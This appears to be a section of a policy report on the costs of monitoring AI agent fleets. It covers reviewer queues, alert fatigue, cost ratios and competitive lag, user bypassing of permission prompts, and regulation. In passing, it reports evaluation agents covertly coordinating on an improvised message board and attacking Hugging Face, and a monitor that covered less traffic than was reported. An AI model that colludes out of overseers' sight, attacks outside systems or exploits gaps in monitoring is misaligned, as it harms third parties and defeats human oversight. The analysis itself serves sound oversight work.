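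A cascade can remove many of these alarms before they reach a person, but it can also dismiss real ones. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested a cascade called AIDA on 1,247 security alerts. In AIDA, one model proposes a verdict and another makes the final decision. The second model overruled the first 31 times, each time dismissing an alert that the first had proposed sending to a person, and all 31 alerts were harmless. AIDA as a whole still missed seven real attacks.

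### Why queues lengthen in bursts

Having enough reviewers on average doesn't guarantee a quick response. If alarms arrive at random and take an average of five minutes each to review, an alarm waits about five minutes on average for a reviewer who is busy half the time. The wait is proportional to *u* / (1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of the reviewer's time in use, so it grows very quickly as the reviewer approaches full capacity. The table gives the average wait for a single reviewer when alarms arrive independently and when the same number per day arrive ten at a time.

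| Share of the reviewer's time in use | Alarms arrive singly | Alarms arrive ten at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 80% | 20 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 90% | 45 minutes | 4.5 hours |
| 95% | 1.6 hours | 9.1 hours |

Alarms from a fleet are likely to come in bursts, because the agents often run on the same model with similar instructions. If an update leads one agent to use a harmless but unfamiliar command, all of them may start using it. Flags from the probe in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* clustered even without such an update. If the flags had been independent, about 69% of runs would have had at least one, but only 59% did, because some runs had several. Clustering means fewer agents stop if each flag stops the agent, but if a person has to deal with each flag, they get several at once.

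A large team is less sensitive to small bursts but can still fall far behind. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the fleet of 1,000 agents produces 300 false alarms an hour, and thirty reviewers on duty can handle 360. If an update then causes one extra false alarm from every agent, the team can work through the extra 1,000 at only 60 an hour, which takes almost 17 hours. A real alarm that arrives just after the burst waits nearly three hours if the reviewers take alarms in order.

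Grouping alarms by cause would save reviewers a great deal of work. If software grouped all 1,000 alarms about the same command, a person could settle them in one review, and the same goes for alarms about 700 agents taking part in one attack. This is a practical reason to have some view of the whole fleet, even if monitors judge each agent separately. However, a real attack that used the same command might be grouped with the harmless alarms and missed.

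### What people can review

Reviewers also get worse as the number of alarms rises. The testers in Anthropic's study stopped fewer dangerous commands the more requests they had already seen, and Srikumar and Nguyen cite a 71% burnout rate among staff who review security alerts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that this fatigue can make sending every decision to a person less safe than sending only some.

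For example, suppose a day's actions include ten harmful ones, and the monitor can rank actions fairly well by how suspicious they are.

| Cases a reviewer gets | Harmful actions among them | Share the reviewer recognises | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 90% | 5.4 |
| 100 | 8 | 60% | 4.8 |
| 200 | 9 | 20% | 1.8 |

The numbers are invented, and the best amount of review depends on how quickly people tire, which a developer would have to measure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which sending selected cases to people raised detection by about 15% compared with having them oversee everything, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The gain might not hold at other false-positive rates.

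People can also misjudge a real alarm. OpenAI's incident report describes an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI shut down the affected service and fixed several faults. But the leaders responsible for the response did not realise how significant the communication between agents was, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. More reviewers would not necessarily have changed this, because the people who handled the alerts had time to investigate them. They lacked a rule that made communication between supposedly isolated agents a reason to stop.

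*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that the developer track the age of the review team's queue, how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they catch deliberately planted errors. Low-risk actions that are easy to reverse don't go to a person. If the remaining work is more than the team can handle, the system has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers.

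The number of reviewers then limits how many agents can be monitored. At five minutes per alarm, a reviewer can handle 12 an hour. If each agent acts every six seconds, one reviewer can cover 40 agents at a false-positive rate of 0.05%, but only five at 0.4%. Either workload leaves the reviewer no spare time, so bursts of alarms would lower these numbers further.

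## How much monitoring can cost before it puts a developer at a disadvantage

A developer short of compute or reviewers can run fewer agents or monitor them less closely. A competitor that monitors its own agents less closely can offer more work for the same money, which puts pressure on the developer to do the same. The competitiveness requirement is that monitoring must not make a system so much slower or more expensive that developers stop monitoring.

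### Where the requirement comes from

AI safety researchers often call the cost of safety a tax. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* defines this as the additional cost of making AI aligned, which roughly means making it do what people intend. The researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between finding ways to pay the tax, for example through an agreement that all developers will bear it, and reducing it through research. Cascades and activation probes reduce the tax on monitoring, while laws and industry agreements make it easier to pay.

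A very strict version of the requirement is that the share of resources spent on safety must fall towards zero as AI becomes more capable. A monitor whose cost is a fixed fraction of the agents' cost fails this test, because its cost grows as fast as their work does. The share may even rise. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a June 2026 Google DeepMind plan for monitoring the company's internal agents, in which Google expects to need increasingly costly measures to contain and oversee them.

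*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) divides competitiveness into two parts. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use a training method without losing all of that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses the same division but calls training competitiveness "implementation competitiveness".

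Hubinger distinguished training competitiveness from performance competitiveness to compare ways to train safe AI, but the distinction also fits monitoring. When OpenAI monitors its training runs and evaluations, it slows the development of its next model, which affects training competitiveness. Anthropic's auto mode affects performance competitiveness because it changes how fast and expensive a finished product is. Hubinger also warns against considering safety alone, since a team that builds nothing is perfectly safe but doesn't improve what everyone else builds. Similarly, a very accurate monitor provides no protection if it is too expensive for anyone to run.

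Applied to monitoring, the argument runs:

1. Developers drop safeguards that make their systems notably worse than their competitors'.
2. Monitoring adds cost and delay.
3. Developers will therefore use only monitoring whose cost and delay are below some limit.

Even if both premises are true, the limit could be 2% or 200%. To estimate the limit, a developer has to convert the cost ratio into something it competes on, such as how much work its agents do or how far ahead it is.

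### From a cost ratio to lost work and lost time

With a fixed amount of hardware, a developer that monitors everything can run

1 / (1 + cost ratio)

times as many agents as it could without monitoring. At a cost ratio of 20%, this is 83%, so it loses 17% of its agents.

The same ratio can be expressed as a delay, because the price of a given level of AI performance keeps falling. A monitored system that costs 20% more today will cost what the unmonitored one costs now after the price has fallen enough to cancel the difference. The lag in years is

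log(1 + cost ratio) / log(factor by which the price falls in a year)

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated this factor from the cost of running AI models on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering between April 2024 and November 2025. Among models with the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition between providers, they attributed a factor of about three a year to better algorithms.

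The table applies both formulas to cost ratios from earlier sections.

| Monitor | Cost ratio | Agents lost | Lag if prices fall tenfold a year | Lag if fivefold | Lag if threefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers (its estimate) | 1% | 1% | 2 days | 2 days | 3 days |
| Same size as the agent, reads each step once (illustrative) | 14% | 12% | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | 6 weeks |
| OpenAI's multistage system (its estimate) | 20% | 17% | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 9 weeks |
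| Same size as the agent, rereads everything at every step (illustrative) | 86% | 46% | 14 weeks | 20 weeks | 29 weeks |
| Reasoning monitor with four times the agent's compute | 400% | 80% | 36 weeks | 52 weeks | 76 weeks |

Every row assumes the developer monitors all its work, so a developer that monitors only some of it loses less. The factors of five and ten suit a customer who compares prices. The factor of three is better for a developer with a fixed amount of hardware, because cheaper chips it hasn't bought and a competitor's price cuts don't give it more computing power.

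These lags are rough estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) takes a factor of 3.22 from the same research, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.54 to 6.75, and calls it much lower than other measures of efficiency progress. Across that interval, a 20% overhead would equal a lag of 5 to 22 weeks. Gundlach and colleagues also found that prices fell much faster at high levels of performance. On the science questions, they fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models but 1.7-fold for the lowest. A lag of one or two months is a reasonable estimate for a developer near the frontier, but the lag could be several months for one that sells basic models.

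Hubinger's definition refers to a team's lead, and rearranging the formula gives the cost ratio that would use up that lead. If prices fall fivefold a year, a cost ratio of 14% would use up a one-month lead, and 50% would use up a three-month lead. If prices fall threefold a year, the figures are 10% and 32%. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models trail the frontier by a few months to a year. A leading company could therefore add OpenAI's 20% and probably stay ahead of those models, but it might fall behind another leading company that had trailed it by only a few weeks.

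For a company selling a product, the lag stays constant as long as the overhead does. In research, the lag may grow because each model helps build the next. If research progress were proportional to monitored compute, losing 17% of that compute would leave a developer two months behind after one year and four months behind after two years. The real loss is probably smaller, since research also depends on people and on compute that needs no monitoring.

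### Why a short delay can matter more than a large bill

An agent that acts every six seconds and waits half a second for each check completes about 8% fewer runs in a day. But the hardware can serve other agents during the wait, so a developer can run 8% more agents at once and complete as much work as before with little extra compute, although each run still takes longer.

The delay from monitoring hardly matters for overnight work. According to Anthropic, the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for research agents that work through the night and leave finished code for people to review in the morning. If checks made a six-hour job 18% longer, a run that started at 8 p.m. would finish at about 3:05 a.m. instead of 2 a.m., when nobody is waiting for it. The same 18% would add almost two minutes each time an engineer waits for a ten-minute job.

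Monitoring delay matters most when agents compete to act first, as they might when buying scarce tickets or trading shares. Suppose two equally good agents race each other, and only one waits half a second for a check at each step. Each step otherwise takes six seconds on average, with a standard deviation of two seconds. The monitored agent is less likely to win a longer race, because the delays add up while the random differences between steps partly cancel out. Its chance of finishing first is about 43% in a race of one step, 29% in a race of ten steps, and 4% in a race of 100 steps.

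In such a race, even a monitor that uses almost no compute could put a developer at a disadvantage if the agent had to wait for it. An asynchronous monitor would often be too late, because instant payments and completed trades are among the hardest actions to undo. The remaining options are a very fast check, such as an activation probe, or a limit on how much an agent can spend before a slower check. Developers in these markets have a strong incentive to remove synchronous monitors, so keeping them may require a rule from the market's operator.

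### Whether people drop costly safeguards

Users of coding agents provide the clearest evidence for the first premise. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions in its coding tool start in a mode that bypasses permission requests, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. The share who had written their own rules to approve shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. These users were avoiding permission requests, which used almost no compute but kept interrupting them.

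Gusto adopted auto mode because these requests were pushing its engineers towards turning the checks off altogether, so for them the monitor replaced a more annoying safeguard. The second premise therefore depends on what the monitor is compared with. A monitor adds delay to a session that would otherwise have no checks, but it may save time in a session where a person would have approved each action. Anthropic reports that users at business customers that have adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). These customers chose to adopt it, so they may have been more productive anyway, and more changes don't necessarily mean more useful work.

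Companies that buy AI also respond to price. According to TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000*, the founder of the AI assistant company Lindy said in June 2026 that it had moved all its traffic from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek V4, saving millions of dollars. The same article cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that companies can save up to 95% by sending routine work to cheaper models. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports that Uber capped spending after using up its annual AI budget in four months, and that Accenture told staff to stop using AI for basic tasks.

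These customers were reacting to much larger price differences than monitoring usually causes. A company that would switch to save 95% might not switch to save 1%, or even 17%. Frontier customers have also accepted rising bills. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models was increasing 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning. At that rate, the bill rises by 20% every three to nine weeks even without monitoring. Buyers of the best models may therefore accept an overhead that would drive away buyers of basic ones.

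AI companies' own behavior is the most direct test of the first premise. In August 2026, OpenAI accepted the overhead of its new monitoring system and paused some of its training. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had argued days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, so OpenAI couldn't have expected its closest competitor to stop too. OpenAI kept the monitoring after the immediate crisis and had expanded it by late October, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

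OpenAI accepted these costs only after its agents had attacked another company. It had left its monitors off during the evaluations that led to the attack, and it is unclear whether it did so to save compute or because it believed the agents were isolated. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that companies that use agents currently choose what to monitor based on their engineering budgets rather than the risks.

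Competition can also make agents harder to monitor even when developers leave their monitors on. *Caution*, an opinion article in Mint, argues that OpenAI chose a commercial advantage over safety by releasing GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly saves compute by writing out less of its reasoning. OpenAI spent visibly on monitoring but also released a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, so its spending on monitors is an incomplete measure of how it responds to competition.

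### Who pays for monitoring

The Next Web reports that an OpenAI spokesperson called the 20% overhead a cost of internal research and said the company would not pass it on to customers. OpenAI might still recover the money indirectly, through higher prices for later models or from investors. The Next Web notes that the company doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030 and was preparing to go public. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's safety effort looked genuine, but said market pressure would partly determine how long it lasted.

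eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes the overhead as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster and expects it to squeeze profit margins. This overstates the cost. On a cluster that ran nothing but monitored agents, the monitors would use a sixth of the total, and OpenAI also uses compute for work outside the monitoring system.

Per employee, the amounts are modest for a company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI says that by mid-August its median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices. A 20% overhead would add $120 a day, or $1,400 for the heaviest users, who ITPro says use more than $7,000 a day. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower, since customer prices include a profit.

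If a company monitored all its customers' agents at the same ratio, the effect on its profits would depend on its compute margin, the share of revenue left after paying for the servers that paying customers use. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly dramatically improved its compute profit margins* puts OpenAI's margin at about 70% in October 2025. Anthropic expected to reach 53% by the end of that year. The table shows how different overheads would change those margins if prices stayed the same.

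| Overhead on all customer use | OpenAI's margin | Anthropic's margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 53% |
| 1% | 69.7% | 52.5% |
| 20% | 64% | 44% |

The same overhead takes a larger share of revenue from the company with the lower margin, because that company already spends more of its revenue on servers. To recover the cost of a 20% overhead, OpenAI would have to raise prices by 6% and Anthropic by about 9%, if customers bought as much as before. The margins behind these figures come from a press report and are a year old, but they illustrate why a 20% increase in computing costs need not require a 20% increase in price.

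Subscriptions leave less room for monitoring costs, because heavy users pay the same as light ones. TechSpot cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that OpenAI loses money on a ChatGPT Plus subscription once the customer uses more than 11.4% of the allowance, and that Anthropic breaks even on its cheaper Claude plans at around 20%. A 20% monitoring overhead would lower these break-even points to 9.5% and 16.7%, while a 1% overhead would hardly change them.

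Anthropic nevertheless decided to absorb the cost of auto mode's monitor on its subscription plans from 7 August 2026. It described the cost as a small number of extra tokens for each tool call. In August, it planned to do the same within about a month for large companies and for developers who pay by the token, and to make auto mode the default for them too. By 22 October, auto mode was still not the default for large companies. The monitor may not be Anthropic's main expense, because customers will probably use more of their allowance when agents can work for hours without stopping for approval.

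Anthropic also has a reason to absorb the cost of monitoring that is unrelated to competitors. Customers have less reason to turn the monitor off if they aren't charged for each check. But if Anthropic pays, it has an incentive to make the monitor use less compute, and customers may not notice if this makes the monitor less accurate.

Falling costs make monitoring easier to afford. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users* reports that OpenAI's engineers more than halved the cost of serving people without an account. If monitoring added 20% to a halved cost, the total would still be 40% lower than before. Guests can use only a few features, so the saving may not carry over to agents. And if competitors find similar savings, an unmonitored system will still be cheaper by the same percentage. DeepSeek published a method that speeds up inference by 60% to 85%,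 and everyone can use it whether or not they monitor their agents.

### What incidents and pauses cost

The comparison so far has left out the losses that unmonitored agents can cause. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Monitoring would offset some of its own overhead if it prevented such pauses.

At a cost ratio of 20%, a developer loses about 17% of its monitored output, equivalent to 61 days a year. Monitoring would have to prevent more than four two-week pauses a year to make up for that lost time. At 1%, the loss is less than four days a year, so preventing one such pause every four years would nearly make up for it. By this measure, monitoring is easy to justify commercially at 1%, but at 20% it is justified only if incidents are frequent or cause much larger losses than a two-week pause.

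The July incident was more expensive. OpenAI also stopped its frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and then had to decide whether each type of job could safely resume. In mid-August, its largest planned training run was on hold, and many jobs involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI mentioned "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no figure.

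Monitoring could not have prevented all of this, because OpenAI slowed its work partly over Astra's hacking ability, which monitoring does not reduce. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's safety framework required suitable safeguards before development could continue at full speed. However, OpenAI used part of the pause to extend its monitoring, which it could have done with less disruption before the attack. Srikumar and Nguyen say that cybersecurity companies also learned that monitoring always costs more when they build it after a breach.

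The Next Web reports that former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argued that a pause should last until a company meets a safety standard, rather than for a fixed time. Under such a rule, a developer that already had good monitoring would resume sooner. Monitoring would then work partly like insurance, since the developer would accept a small constant overhead to shorten a rare pause.

There is weak evidence, as with OpenAI's later replay of the incident, that monitoring would have stopped the attack. OpenAI says that, based on tests it ran afterwards, the safeguards it already used for its public products would have prevented it. If so, OpenAI could have avoided much of the cost of monitoring its evaluations by extending an existing system to them.

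A developer that counts only its own losses will still spend too little on monitoring. For example, OpenAI's lost training time doesn't include the harm to Hugging Face, which had to deal with a break-in. The more an incident hurts other people, the less we can rely on a developer's commercial interest to fund enough monitoring, unless the law makes it pay for the damage.

### When everyone has to pay

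If every developer had to accept the same 20% overhead, each would lose 17% of its monitored output, but none would gain an advantage over the others. Christiano describes this approach as paying the tax through coordination. It can work even if the overhead is large, although developers and governments will find it easier to agree on a small one.

A rule would remove the disadvantage only if it covered the competitors that customers could switch to. Lindy switched to a Chinese model, so a rule that applied only to American companies would not have removed that option. Anyone with enough hardware can also run an openly available model without a monitor, so a rule for such models would need to cover the companies that run agents as well as those that train the models.

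Authorities would also need a way to check compliance without relying on developers' own reports. Outside testers found that OpenAI's monitor had probably covered less of its coding traffic than the company had reported. A rule that required monitoring but set no minimum standard would also let developers compete by using weaker monitors. In the earlier illustration, replacing a monitor of the agent's size with a much cheaper one could cut a developer's cost ratio from 86% to 2%, and both would count as monitoring every step.

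Existing and proposed rules are mostly less specific than this:

| Measure | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | People must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively | Law, but these duties do not apply yet |
| AI Kill Switch Act (United States) | New duties for AI after the July attack | Bill introduced in July 2026 |
| International AI Safety Report (2026 edition) | Monitoring of agents' inputs, outputs and chains of thought | Recommendation |
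| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Government help to build tools that could slow automated AI development | Request signed by AI companies |
| OpenAI's monitoring rules | Monitoring of its most capable models when they use tools | Company policy |

The EU's requirement that AI be "effectively overseen", quoted by Srikumar and Nguyen, concerns oversight by people. A company with thousands of agents might need AI monitors to achieve this, but the wording doesn't require a monitor to check each action before it runs. Rep. Lieu's office describes the American bill as a response to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has called for a law requiring it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself, but such a law would require disclosure rather than monitoring.

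Of the measures in the table, only OpenAI's policy requires AI systems to monitor agents as they work, and OpenAI can change it. The company was already adding requirements to its safety framework in August, but a company under more financial pressure could remove requirements just as easily. The policy may still encourage other developers to adopt something similar, but it doesn't protect OpenAI from a competitor that decides not to.

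### Full monitoring only for risky work

A developer may not need full monitoring for every use. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies match monitoring to the risk of each use, because an agent that summarises meeting notes needs less monitoring than one that checks whether a loan application complies with the law. They compare current practice to a hospital that chooses which patients to monitor based on the price of the sensors.

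Suppose 5% of a developer's agent compute goes to work that could cause serious damage. If monitoring adds 20% to the compute for that work and 1% to the rest, the total overhead is about 2%, equivalent to a lag of four or five days if prices fall fivefold a year. If 30% of the work is risky, the overhead is 6.7% and the lag is about two weeks. A reasoning monitor that uses four times as much compute as the agent would add only 4% if the developer limited it to 1% of the work.

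These savings depend on sorting work correctly by risk, and an agent's task can be a poor guide to its risk. The agents in the July incident were taking a test in what OpenAI believed was an isolated environment, so a system that sorted work by its intended purpose might have put them in the low-risk group. It is safer to sort by what an agent could reach if it misbehaved, including passwords, payment systems and network connections. A developer can then make more work low-risk by removing access that the agent doesn't need. Srikumar and Nguyen agree that such limits matter, but point out that the limits work only against failures that someone has predicted. Low-risk work therefore still needs some monitoring.

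Tiering also leaves the full overhead on some of the most competitive work. OpenAI's 20% applies mainly to training and evaluating its most capable models, where a lag of a month or two matters more than it would for an agent that summarises meetings. Even if its average overhead is low, a developer still has an incentive to cut monitoring there. For that work, it needs either a monitor with a lower cost ratio or some assurance that its closest competitors bear a similar overhead.
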